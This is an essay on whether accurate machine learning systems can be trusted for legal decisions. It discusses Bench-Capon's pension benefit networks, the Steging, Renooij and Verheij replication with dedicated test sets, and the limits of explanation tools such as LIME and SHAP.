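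When some cases remain unchecked, the reasons behind the correct decisions matter. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, imagines a chess player who chooses a move because it makes the board look balanced. The move may happen to be the best available, but nobody who knew the reason would take the player's advice about the next move.

### Whether reliable performance is enough

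Some philosophers think good results are enough, at least in medicine. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, attributes this view to Alex London, who argued in 2019 that doctors often lack a theory of why their treatments work. Aspirin, for example, was used for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. On this view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate system because its reasoning is easier to follow will harm patients through missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

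Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a related theory called computational reliabilism. They hold that a doctor is justified in believing a system's recommended dose of chemotherapy, even without following the calculation, if the system is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They doubt that a second program can solve the problem of opacity by displaying the workings of the first, because the second program is opaque too and its user needs some reason to believe it.

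Computational reliabilists look for four kinds of evidence that an algorithm is reliable: comparison with known solutions and experimental data, checks on whether a result is an artefact of the model, past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. *Beyond transparency* (2025) emphasises that this evidence comes from outside the algorithm and does not depend on revealing its internal workings.

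According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), reliability gives a person defeasible reasons to use an output, which further evidence can defeat. The theory does not require doctors to obey a reliable system. Durán and Jongsma also separate believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable system detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could appeal to safety. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's argument compelling, but still see grounds for fear in the gap between justifying a belief and justifying an action.

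The argument is harder to apply to legal entitlement. A biopsy can show whether a mole was cancerous, and researchers can count how many patients recover, without knowing why the system gave its answer. But no later event shows whether a claimant was entitled to a pension benefit. That depends on whether the claimant met the conditions for the benefit, so to measure a network's reliability, researchers must either apply those conditions themselves or rely on the decisions of officials, who may have applied them wrongly.

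A single reliability figure can also hide very different results for different people. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) criticises computational reliabilism because reliability can be assessed at many levels, which may give different verdicts. The rule that ignores age and distance is right about 99.8% of type A claimants but never about those who fail only the age condition. A refused or wrongly paid claimant belongs to both groups, so the theory needs a criterion for which group's figure counts.

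Computational reliabilism's use of expert knowledge makes part of a system's rationale relevant again. Buijsman gives the example of a system that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a technical accuracy test, but it would still be unacceptable under computational reliabilism because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable indicator of criminality. That verdict is sensible, but it depends on independent knowledge of which factors are acceptable. In this version of reliabilism, as in Bench-Capon's view, a developer needs domain knowledge and a test score is not sufficient.

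Buijsman's main objection is that an accurate system does not necessarily lead to better decisions. In one experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. When the system disagreed with them, they kept their original answer in 72% of cases. In another experiment, professional recruiters did worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, because they put in less effort when the advice was better.

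Buijsman concedes that current explanation tools have mostly failed to improve such results, and that this objection would no longer apply if an opaque system produced better final decisions. A claimant would still need to know the reasons for a refusal.

### Robbins's catch-22

Robbins agrees that accuracy is enough for some decisions. His examples include a program that flags suspicious moles for a biopsy and another that checks emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The second was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators. He thinks the need for an explanation depends on the decision rather than on the machine. Refusing a loan requires an explanation and, by the same reasoning, so does refusing a benefit.

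For decisions of this kind, Robbins argues that the demand for an explainable learning system is self-defeating. Suppose the explanation for a bank system's refusal of a loan is that the applicant is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. To reject this explanation, an employee has to know that these considerations are unacceptable. Likewise, to accept a low ratio of debt to savings as a reason for approval, the employee has to know that this consideration is acceptable. But if the bank already knows which considerations are acceptable, Robbins says, it can program them directly and doesn't need a system that learns.

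If nobody knows which considerations are acceptable, an explanation cannot justify the decision. Robbins gives the example of a program that paints a modern picture and explains every brushstroke. There is no agreed list of good reasons for a brushstroke, so the viewer has nothing to check the explanation against. In medicine, an unexpected consideration such as eye colour might suggest a hypothesis, but once researchers had confirmed it, they could program that consideration too.

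Robbins's argument works well for the pension benefit. All six conditions are known and precise, so an agency should program them and would gain nothing by training a network. Hunter had given similar advice about cases generated from a rule.

It works less well for loans, because a bank may know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how to combine them. It may know that debt, income and savings are relevant, but not how much extra income makes up for a certain level of debt. Partial knowledge is sometimes enough. In Robbins's example, an employee can reject an explanation that cites height and race just by knowing that these factors are unacceptable, without having a formula for a good loan. In most legal domains, people probably have this kind of partial knowledge of the rule.

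### What partial knowledge can test

Software engineers have a similar difficulty, which they call the oracle problem. An oracle is any means of determining the correct output for a given input. Many programs, such as those that simulate the weather, have no practical oracle, because the tester would need a second, correct program to check the first.

Metamorphic testing avoids the need for known answers by checking whether a program's outputs are related to each other as they should be. A tester may not know the sine of 37 degrees to ten decimal places, but knows that it must equal the sine of 143 degrees. If the program gives different values for the two, it has a fault, even though the tester cannot say which value is wrong. Steging and colleagues compare their dedicated test sets to unit testing, in which a programmer checks one component on cases with known answers. Metamorphic tests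 only require the tester to know a relation between the answers.

A tester who knows only part of a legal rule can derive such relations from it. The tester may know a necessary condition, a forbidden or irrelevant factor, or which way a fact should influence the decision. The table shows tests based on such knowledge, applied to the rule that ignores age and distance. Each test starts with a claim that the rule approves and changes one fact.

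| What the tester knows | Change to the approved claim | Required result | Does the rule pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No child is a pensioner | Set the age to 10 | Refusal | No |
| Growing older never ends entitlement | Raise the age | Approval | Yes |
| The distance limit works in opposite directions for in-patients and out-patients | Switch the patient type | Not approval of both versions | No |
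| The claimant's street is irrelevant | Change the street | Same decision | Yes |

The age test is easier to construct than Bench-Capon's probe because the tester needs to know only one of the six conditions rather than all six. The tester takes a claim the system has approved and changes the claimant's age to ten. The new claim should be refused whatever the other conditions are, so approving it exposes the fault.

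The test based on growing older misses the same fault, because a rule that ignores age gives the same answer at every age and so can never treat an older person worse. Knowing the direction of an effect helps to catch a system that reverses the effect, but not one that ignores it.

Detecting a small error in a network's rule requires precise knowledge of the correct rule. A test case with a ten-year-old would not expose the error in Bench-Capon's retrained network, which would still reject a child because the pension ages it had learned were only somewhat too low.

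Partial knowledge can also mislead. A tester who knows that the benefit pays for travel might assume that a longer journey always strengthens a claim. This is true only for spouses of out-patients, so the tester would find fault with a system that correctly applied the law to spouses of in-patients. Forbidden factors are also hard to test for, because a system can rely on a proxy, a fact that is correlated with the forbidden one. If a system used an applicant's neighbourhood as a proxy for race, changing the recorded race would not reveal this.

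Partial knowledge therefore answers one side of Robbins's dilemma, because it can be too little to program the rule but enough to show that a system's rationale is unacceptable. It cannot show that a rationale is acceptable in every respect, because a system may pass all the tests and still ignore a condition the tester does not know about.

### Who certifies the standard

Even a test based on partial knowledge needs someone to decide what counts as knowledge. The tester can quote the statute for a pension age, but for an open-textured condition such as good cause for a late claim, experts may disagree, or the courts may not have decided the point.

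Medicine has similar disputes. Durán and Jongsma note that doctors disagree about many diagnoses, about which risks are acceptable, and even about whether some illnesses exist. Buijsman adds that accuracy itself can be hard to define in social and evaluative matters. Computational reliabilists count some institutional practices as evidence of reliability, and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* lists public and expert debate and stress-testing among them. These practices let people keep challenging and correcting a system, much as Kripke's community corrects its speakers.

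In law, unlike medicine, some people have the authority to settle a question as well as expertise in it. A court can overrule a panel of experienced officials even when they all agree about good cause. Their agreement is evidence of how the agency decides claims, but it does not make the agency's reading of the statute correct.

When the law is unsettled, a tester can still check the network on points that both sides accept, without taking sides. Two judges may disagree about whether bad advice from a neighbour is good cause, but agree that the claimant's religion is irrelevant and that a longer stay in hospital does not weaken the excuse. The tester can also report which judge's view the network's answers match on the disputed point, but cannot call either answer an error before a court has ruled.

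A later ruling or amendment can also make correct answers wrong even if the network's weights don't change. Test results for an open-textured condition therefore need a date and the name of the authority for each expected answer.

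## Repeating the experiment and testing one condition at a time

Bench-Capon reported a single score for each network on each test. He used software that is now obsolete and 2,400 training claims, a small number by later standards. Weak early networks or a shortage of data might therefore have caused the missing conditions. To find out, Cor Steging and Bart Verheij of the University of Groningen and Silja Renooij of Utrecht University repeated the experiment in 2021.

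The researchers who repeated the experiment kept the six conditions, the 52 noise inputs and the three sizes of network, but used scikit-learn, a programming library, and a modern training method. They trained networks on 2,400 claims and, separately, on 50,000. They ran each set-up 50 times, each time generating new claims, training a new network and testing it, and reported the averages. Repetition matters because a network's random starting weights and the random claims it receives both affect what it learns.

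### The same fault with more data

These are the average percentage scores of the network with one hidden layer. The last two columns show its scores on the dedicated test sets for age and distance.

| Training data | Type A test | Type B test | Age and sex | Patient type and distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 type A claims | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| 50,000 type A claims | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
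| 2,400 type B claims | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.40 | 85.77 |
| 50,000 type B claims | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |

The first row closely matches the 1993 result. The network was right about 98.97% of type A claims but only 72.39% of type B claims. The score of 52.14% on the age set is worse than the 57.5% that refusing everyone would get. It is about what a network would score if it refused children aged ten and under and approved everyone else. The average score on the distance set was 50.05%, and approving everyone would score 50%. The standard deviation between runs was only 0.09 points, so practically all 50 networks ignored distance.

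With about twenty times as much type A data, the network learned a little about both the age and distance conditions. Its accuracy on type B claims, 80.98%, is still below the 83.3% that a rule would score by applying the other four conditions perfectly and ignoring these two. Since the network caught some failures on age and distance, it must also have made other mistakes.

The kind of data mattered more than the amount. A network trained on 2,400 type B claims did far better on both dedicated sets than one trained on 50,000 type A claims. With 50,000 type B claims, the scores rose to 98.51% and 97.17%. The output of Steging and colleagues' three-layer networks now changed at age 60 for women and 65 for men, as the rule requires, whereas the output of Bench-Capon's retrained networks had changed at 45 and 50.

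In Bench-Capon's 1993 experiment, retraining on type B data did not reduce accuracy on type A claims. In the replication, it reduced accuracy from 98.97% to 96.13% with the smaller training set and from 99.80% to 99.64% with the larger one. A developer who had only type A test claims and chose the more accurate network would have chosen the one with the worse rationale both times. Bench-Capon suspected that the most accurate network may not have the soundest rationale, and the replication supports this much better than his own comparison did.

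The first network might be right about 99% of real claims or nearer 72%, depending on how real claims fail, which the researchers have described differently in two papers. In the replication, they say that officials typically refuse a benefit because of one failed condition, which fits type B. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij call type A the most realistic because its designer controls so little of how the cases fail. Neither statement is based on a count of actual refusals.

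Other kinds of learning programs have also missed conditions of the same benefit. Steging and colleagues describe one, HeRo, which produces logical rules that a person can read. Its rules for the pension benefit were highly accurate but omitted the contribution record. A reader could see all the rules but would still need to know the law to notice the omission.

### Learning the two conditions on their own

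Steging and colleagues tested whether age and distance were too hard for networks of this size. They reduced the benefit to these two conditions and removed the noise inputs, which left four facts about each claim. After training on 50,000 type A claims, the network with one hidden layer scored 99.68% on the age set and 97.75% on the distance set, compared with 60.22% and 64.44% after training on the same amount of type A data for the full benefit. The networks could represent both conditions, so something about the full benefit had kept the networks from learning them.

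The number of errors caused by ignoring a condition explains much of the difference. In the reduced benefit, a quarter of all type A claims are designed to fail on distance, and about 38% of those claimants happen to be old enough. A network that applied the age condition perfectly but ignored distance would get almost one claim in ten wrong. In the full benefit, a network that applied the other five conditions perfectly but ignored distance would get only about one claim in 2,200 wrong, so training would have almost no errors to correct.

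The reduced benefit also had no noise, which might have helped the networks. In *Responsible AI*, a bachelor's thesis that Steging supervised, Rijsbosch removed the noise from the full benefit but kept all six conditions. Networks trained on type A data then scored around 85% on type B claims, compared with about 74% with the noise. Irrelevant inputs therefore did some harm, contrary to Bench-Capon's conclusion, but most of the gap between the two tests remained. Rijsbosch also tried networks with more nodes in each layer, which reached at most about 80%.

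### A three-step method

Bench-Capon had probed his networks with specially constructed claims, and Steging and colleagues turned this into a general procedure:

1. Measure the system's accuracy in the usual way, and continue only if it is high enough.
2. Use expert knowledge of the domain to build a dedicated test set for each part of the rule to be checked.
3. Run the system on these sets, and compare its outputs with the outputs that the rule requires.

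The procedure works for any kind of learning system, because the tester needs only its answers. To build the age set, the tester creates claimants who satisfy the other five conditions, covering the combinations of age and sex, and marks each claimant as entitled or not according to the pension ages. Steging and colleagues used ages in steps of five years, which gave 40 combinations, and included each one 1,000 times.

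The sets also make it possible to measure faults that Bench-Capon had only shown in graphs. His retrained network, which treated women as eligible from age 45 and men from 50, would be wrong about women of 45, 50 and 55 and men of 50, 55 and 60. Those are six of the age set's 40 combinations of age and sex, so the network would have scored 85% on that set. The replication's networks averaged 86.40% after training on the same amount of type B data, which suggests that they had a fault of about the same size.

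The first step, checking accuracy, is the weakest. Steging and colleagues reason that nobody will bother to examine the rationale of an inaccurate system, and they let the user choose the pass mark. But in their results, a pass mark of 97% on type A claims would have admitted the network trained on 2,400 type A claims and excluded the one trained on 2,400 type B claims, which had a much better rationale. Running the dedicated sets on every candidate would be safer, and a computer can do this in moments once someone has built them.

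Most of the work is in the second step, and the method does not specify how to construct the sets, a limitation acknowledged in the 2021 study. Constructing them is easy for the pension benefit because its conditions are independent. In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij added a fourth step, in which the developer retrains the system on data designed to correct the faults the sets exposed.

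### Dutch tort law

Steging and colleagues also tried the method on a real statute, Articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch Civil Code, which cover the duty to repair damage. The act that caused the damage must be unlawful, meaning it violated a right, a statutory duty or an unwritten rule of proper social conduct. It must also be imputable to the person, through fault or a cause for which the person is answerable by law or common opinion. A ground of justification can make an act lawful. There is also no duty to repair if the violated norm was not meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred.

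Steging and colleagues encoded this as ten yes-or-no facts: whether there was damage, whether the act caused it, the three kinds of violation, the three grounds of imputation, justification, and the purpose of the norm.

One fact, the violation of a statutory duty, helps to make an act unlawful but also brings in the question of the norm's purpose. A tester who varies it to check unlawfulness may accidentally make the purpose condition fail too, and has to leave those cases out. The resulting set for unlawfulness has 168 cases, and the one for imputability has 128. (The study's formulas swap the names of these two conditions, but the sizes of the sets fit the Civil Code's usage, which is followed here.)

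The researchers first trained networks on 5,000 cases, which they treat as covering every possible case. Networks with one or two hidden layers then scored 100% on all the tests, and those with three scored at least 99.5%. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because the networks had already seen almost all the test cases.

They then trained networks on only 500 cases, which included about 35% of the possible ones. Half the training cases involved a duty to repair, as did half the cases in the ordinary test. The results were as follows, again as average percentages:

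| Hidden layers | Ordinary test | All 1,024 cases | Unlawfulness set | Imputability set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.45 | 97.24 | 92.80 | 91.22 |
| 2 | 99.03 | 98.27 | 95.71 | 94.38 |
| 3 | 98.23 | 96.83 | 92.96 | 91.45 |

A score of 91% on imputability is only slightly better than a network could get by ignoring imputability. In 112 of the 128 cases in that set, the act is imputable and there is a duty to repair, so a network that always found a duty would score 87.5%. These networks scored only four to seven points higher. In later work, the same researchers switched to the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which a network that always returns the same answer scores zero.

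The training data again explain the failure. Only 16 of the 912 possible cases without a duty fail on imputability alone. A training set of 500 contains 250 cases without a duty, including about four of this kind on average. Ignoring imputability would lower accuracy on the ordinary test by less than one percentage point. Tort law is a real domain with a different structure from the pension benefit, but several conditions can fail together there too, so a network can again get most cases right without learning every condition.

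### An error rate that does not fit

Steging and colleagues report that the networks wrongly found a duty to repair in 87.5% of the cases where the act was not imputable, and conclude that the networks "largely ignored" imputability. The figure comes from the three-layer network's average output on those cases, which was 0.875 but should have been 0.

An error rate of 87.5% on the non-imputable cases does not agree with the accuracy scores. The study reports that the networks made no mistakes when the act was imputable, so all their errors must have come from the 16 non-imputable cases, which are an eighth of the set. The three-layer network was wrong on 8.55% of the whole set, or about 68% of the non-imputable cases. The same calculation gives 70% for the network with one hidden layer and 45% for the one with two. An error rate of 87.5% would have meant an accuracy of about 89%, which is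 lower than any of the networks' average scores.

Treating the output as a degree of confidence does not remove the conflict. Suppose the three-layer network output 1 in the 68% of cases it got wrong, and just under 0.5, the highest output that counts as a refusal, in all the others. Its average output would still be only 0.84.

The figures for unlawfulness also conflict, in the opposite direction. An average output of 0.018 on lawful acts suggests almost no errors, but an accuracy of 92.96% implies that the network got 21% of them wrong. The averages of 0.875 and 0.018 may come from a single network, because 0.875 is exactly 14 out of 16 and 0.018 is 1 out of the 56 lawful acts, rounded. That could explain the conflict, but the study describes both figures as averages over 50 runs, and the published results are not enough to tell which is right.

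The accuracy scores are probably the better guide, because they are reported for all three sizes of network, along with their variation. By that measure, the networks had partly learned imputability, to widely varying degrees. The standard deviation between runs was about four points, equivalent to five of the 16 cases, so some networks had probably nearly learned the condition while others had not learned it. Even the lowest of these estimates would mean that a network held nearly half of the people in such cases liable for damage that the law does not impute to them.

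### Generated puzzles for language models

The same researchers have since tested language models on problems with known answers. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) wrote a program that generates puzzles about witnesses, described in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*. The rule is to believe witnesses unless there is testimony that they are lying. If Alice says that the train is late and Bob says that Alice is lying, the model should not believe that the train is late. If Charlie then says that Bob is lying, Alice becomes believable again.

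In a simple chain like this, the first witness is believable if the number of witnesses is odd. The program can lengthen the chain and change the names and statements, so a model cannot succeed by memorising published answers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 72% of puzzles with up to 25 witnesses. It did well with odd numbers of witnesses and nearly always solved puzzles with two, but did poorly with every even number from four upwards. It tended to believe the first witness regardless of what later witnesses said.

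Another set of puzzles had several chains of accusations against the same witness. The correct answer was "no" in 91% of them, so a program that always answered "no" would have beaten all six models tested on the full set, the best of which scored 87%. Shuffling the statements raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 52% to 75%, although their order doesn't affect the correct answer. Accuracy rose because the model was less likely to rate the original witness as believable when that witness no longer came first, and "no" was usually correct.

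OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, solved all 75 simple chains it was given. It made 22 mistakes on 262 branching puzzles, which were chosen because other models had failed them, and each mistake came from accepting testimony it should have discounted. These scores are a poor guide to current models, which are far more capable. Steging and colleagues' method is still useful, though, because they found the faults by sorting the answers by puzzle structure and by changing something that should not matter.

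### Conditions nobody tested

A dedicated test set can expose only the fault it was built for. The 2021 study used sets for only two of the six pension conditions, the two that Bench-Capon had already identified as missing, so a reader might have concluded that the network had learned the other four. Rijsbosch built sets for all six and averaged the results over 100 runs. After training on 2,400 type A claims, the network with one hidden layer scored 84% on the set for marriage, 85% on absence, 79% on capital and 77% on contributions. It had learned none of the six conditions properly.

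Rijsbosch found a similar pattern with six conditions adapted from the Dutch childcare benefit. A network trained on 28,000 claims that could fail several conditions scored 98.57% on similar claims. It learned two yes-or-no conditions almost perfectly, but scored only 63% on the condition about nationality and residence permits and 69% on the one about hours of care and hourly rates. A tester who checked only the first two would have missed these weaknesses. The rule was still partly artificial, since in the real benefit, for example, income affects the amount paid and is not a fixed limit.

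The sets test whether a system has learned the conditions it needs, but they may not show whether it has also learned others. Suppose a network had learned from biased records to refuse claimants from a certain neighbourhood. If the age set contained few people from there, the score would hardly change, and if it contained many, the tester would see errors without knowing their cause.

A test set for a single condition can still miss errors in how a network applies it. The age set uses five-year steps, so a network that paid women from the age of 56 would get a perfect score. Testing every age would catch this error.

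### Rules nobody can write down

Even when there is a statute, a tester also has to interpret it to write a rule for marking the answers. As Steging and colleagues quote it, the Civil Code's exception for justified acts covers all three kinds of violation, including violations of unwritten rules. Their formula, which follows an earlier model by Verheij, applies the exception only to violations of rights and statutory duties. There may be a good legal reason for this, for example that justified conduct does not violate an unwritten rule of proper conduct. But applying the exception to all three kinds would remove the duty to repair in 42 of the 112 cases that have one. A network that had learned this broader reading would fail the test, and only a lawyer could say whether the network or the test was wrong.

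Some of the ten facts are legal conclusions, such as whether the act violated an unwritten rule of proper social conduct and whether the person is answerable according to common opinion. The networks received the answers as ones and zeros, so a person had already decided the open-textured part of each case, as in the Theft Act network that Aikenhead criticised. The experiment therefore tests whether a network can combine such conclusions correctly, not whether it can reach them.

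To test that, someone would have to describe conduct in ordinary facts, such as what a builder knew about a wall and how many people walked past it, and label each description proper or improper. Decided cases would supply some of the labels. But a dedicated test set is most useful when its cases are close to the boundary of a condition, and for an unwritten rule those are the cases on which lawyers disagree or no court has ruled.

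## Whether explanation tools can expose a wrong rationale

Tools that show how a network uses its inputs can reveal a good deal about what the network does, but a reader still has to know what it should do. These tools seem to avoid a requirement of dedicated test sets, which need a rule that someone can write down. If a tool could display the network's rationale, a lawyer could judge it by reading it. Bench-Capon tried an early method of this kind in 1993, and researchers have since developed much better ones.

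### Running the network in reverse

Bench-Capon trained a reversed network, with the decision as the input and the 64 facts about a claim as the outputs, to see whether it could reveal which facts mattered. If a fact had nothing to do with entitlement, its output should be about 0.5, so he ranked the facts by their distance from that value.

The 12 top-ranked inputs included 10 of the 12 relevant facts. Marriage ranked first, with an output of 0.995, and absence from the UK ranked second, with 0.016. A low output means that the fact counts against a claim. Two noise inputs, at 0.776 and 0.720, ranked above the claimant's sex, at 0.354. The two relevant facts outside the top 12 were distance, at 0.56, and patient type, at 0.409.

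Distance and patient type were missing because the distance condition works in opposite directions for in-patients and out-patients, so neither fact is informative without the other. About half of all entitled claimants are visiting in-patients, and the average distance for the whole group is about 50 miles, as they would be if neither fact mattered. Steging and colleagues compare this condition to the logical function XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. A method that gives each fact a single value, without regard to the other, returns 0.5 for both.

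Another weakness of the method is that its outputs are close to the average values among entitled claimants, so they probably describe the claims better than they describe any network's rationale. For example, the five outputs for contributions average 0.84, and 83% of entitled claimants have paid in any given year if every permitted contribution record is equally common. Age ranked ninth, although two of the networks trained on type A data ignored it.

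### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools, explain one decision at a time. Both produce feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributed to the output.

LIME takes a case, such as a refused claim, and creates many variants of it by changing or removing inputs. It runs the variants through the network and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, giving more influence to variants close to the original. The weights are the scores. Each input has one weight, so the sum has no term for a combination such as "in-patient and nearby".

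SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the inputs. Let *v*(*S*) be the network's expected output when only the inputs in the set *S* are known, which is the definition in *midr* (2025). If the network has *d* inputs, the Shapley value of input *j* is a sum over every set *S* that leaves out *j*:

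score of *j* = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* and *j*) − *v*(*S*)]

The score for input *j* is the change in the expected output when *j* is revealed, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the inputs one at a time. The scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the network's output for this case and its average output. With 64 inputs, calculating each score exactly would require more than nine quintillion sets of the other inputs, so programs such as KernelSHAP estimate the scores from a sample of sets.

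The scores also depend on how the program fills in the unknown inputs. If it knows that a claimant is 84, it can draw her contribution record from all claimants or only from people of a similar age. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that these two choices can produce contradictory explanations when inputs are correlated, as age and account balance often are in credit scoring.

### Two distance rules and their scores

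A made-up example shows what the scores leave out. Suppose all claimants meet the other five conditions, distances are spread evenly from 0 to 100 miles, and in-patients and out-patients are equally common. One network applies the correct limit of 50 miles, and another wrongly applies a limit of 40. Both approve a claimant visiting an in-patient 30 miles away. The table gives the expected output, which here is the probability of approval.

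| What is known about the claim | Correct 50-mile rule | Wrong 40-mile rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| In-patient | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 30 miles | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| In-patient and 30 miles | 1 | 1 |

Under the correct rule, learning the patient type first changes nothing, and learning it after the distance adds 0.5. Its score is the average, 0.25, and distance also scores 0.25. Under the wrong rule, learning the patient type first subtracts 0.1 and learning it second adds 0.5, so it scores 0.2. Learning the distance first adds nothing and learning it second adds 0.6, so it scores 0.3.

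SHAP does better than the reversed network here, because it gives both facts a substantial score. But neither pair of scores shows which rule is right. A reader who already knew the form of the condition could work out the limit the network applies, because in this example the limit in miles is 200 times the score for patient type. A score of 0.2 therefore means a limit of 40 miles. The reader would still need the statute to know that the limit should be 50.

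### SHAP and LIME on the benefit networks

In 2021, Steging and colleagues applied SHAP and LIME to the pension benefit networks from their replication. For each network, they averaged the SHAP scores for 500 type A claims. They also examined 120 individual LIME explanations, which agreed with the SHAP results.

The tools exposed the fault in the network trained on 2,400 type A claims. Sex and patient type were not among the 20 inputs with the highest scores, and distance scored about the same as the noise inputs. When the network was trained on 50,000 type A claims, patient type and distance had high scores, and the noise inputs scored lower than before. These scores looked much as they should for a sound rationale, but the network still failed the dedicated tests for age and distance. It had begun to use the right facts without combining them correctly. Steging and colleagues concluded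 that neither high accuracy nor high scores for the right inputs can guarantee a sound rationale.

Sex still had a low score in the larger experiment, but the researchers could explain this because sex matters only between the ages of 60 and 65. When sex was missing from the chart in the smaller experiment, they had counted that as part of the evidence of a fault. A low score for sex is therefore hard to interpret, even for someone who knows the rule.

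The tools' success with the smaller data set also depended on the user knowing the rule. A chart that ranks distance among the noise inputs looks wrong only to someone who knows that distance matters. Anyone else might think that the network had correctly ignored 55 irrelevant inputs, when only 52 were irrelevant.

A score can also differ from a legal reason in a single case. One of the explained claims came from a woman of 84 who was entitled to the benefit despite having missed the first of her five contributions. The tools scored the missed contribution against her. Steging and colleagues find this reasonable, since an unpaid contribution is generally evidence against entitlement. But it made no legal difference to her claim, because four contributions are enough.

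### Looking for a fault that nobody has mentioned

Steging and colleagues knew which conditions the networks had missed. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether explanations help people who do not know what the fault is. They trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis in X-rays of knees, and identify breeds of dog. For some networks, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. This gave the network a shortcut, a signal that predicts the recorded outcome but is not a legitimate reason for it.

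They then checked whether each network had learned the shortcut by adding the signal to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted a network as "spurious" if more than 85% of its answers switched to the class associated with the signal, and as "normal" if less than 10% did.

The study compared three kinds of explanation. Heatmaps, which are feature attributions for images, highlight the pixels that contributed most to a decision. Concept scores measure how strongly a decision depends on a concept the user chooses, such as "hospital tag". The third kind lists the training images that most influenced a decision.

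Heatmaps often revealed a visible signal when the researchers knew what it was and looked at images that contained it. The heatmaps' similarity to an ideal heatmap, where 1 is a perfect match, ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 for the tag on hand X-rays, but only from 0.13 to 0.21 for the blurred background. The heatmaps also gave false alarms. Even for normal networks, which did not rely on the tag, their similarity to a heatmap of the tag alone was 0.46 to 0.61.

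The researchers also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge the networks that identified dogs. They warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
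|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants rejected the spurious networks only when they were both warned and shown concept scores. Unwarned participants who saw heatmaps or concept scores did rate the spurious networks one point lower than the normal ones. This is a sign of doubt, but a median rating of 3 would not stop a faulty network from going into use.

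The results may not carry over directly to benefit claims, where the inputs are facts rather than pixels and the reader may be an experienced official. But people using these tools face a similar difficulty in any domain. To notice a shortcut, a person using a heatmap normally has to inspect a case that contains the signal and recognise that it should not matter, while a person using concept scores has to think of testing that concept. Adebayo and colleagues add that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately requires domain expertise. For example, a hospital tag is suspicious only to a viewer who knows that it has nothing to do with the age of a bone.

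### Testing the tools on planted rules

Participants might have missed the shortcuts because the explanations were poor or because they could not interpret good ones. Researchers can examine the quality of the explanations separately by applying the tools to models in which they have planted a rule.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand in *XAI-Units*, so that training could not produce the wrong rule. When a network only added up weighted inputs, KernelSHAP's scores matched the expected ones. When the output required several facts to be true together, KernelSHAP's mean squared error was 0.355, compared with 0.010 for another program that estimates Shapley values by sampling. Both programs estimate the same quantity, so much of KernelSHAP's error here probably comes from its method of approximation.

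These errors also depend on how the correct score is defined. Lee and colleagues calculated that score by replacing inputs with a reference value, usually zero, so a tool that defines contribution differently may disagree without malfunctioning. Their tests did find one definite error, in a popular software library's version of a tool called DeepLIFT. This version gave high scores to inputs that the researchers had designed to have no effect on the answer.

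Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, also tested explanation tools using inputs known to be irrelevant. They trained networks on data generated from logical rules, and their standard was that no irrelevant input should score higher than a relevant one. None of the tools they tested captured all the necessary information in every situation. Scores for pairs of inputs had practical advantages for telling logical relations apart.

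*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) shows why pairs of words matter. Delaunay tested language models that return a probability for each possible decision without writing out any reasons. He gave them secret rules, such as that a patient needs immediate care if the medical note contains certain code words. Some rules required either of two words, and others required both.

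KernelSHAP ranked the right words highest in every case with two or three code words. LIME found 98% of the words when both were required, 89% when either of two was enough, and 57% when any of three was enough. It did worse in the last two cases because removing one word hardly changes the output while another remains. But even a perfect ranking does not show whether the rule is "and" or "or", which in a statute is the difference between requiring two conditions and accepting either one. When both words are present, single-word Shapley scores divide the credit equally under either rule.

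Scores for pairs of inputs can distinguish "and" rules from "or" rules. They measure how much the effect of two inputs together differs from the sum of their separate effects, and are positive for "and" and negative for "or". With outputs expressed as probabilities, Delaunay recovered the rule in every case where both words were required, in 82% of cases where either of two words was enough, and in 57% where any of three was enough. Converting the probabilities to log-odds, a scale that spreads out values close to 0 and 1, raised the last two figures to 100% and 89% but lowered the figure for "and" rules from 100% to 92%.

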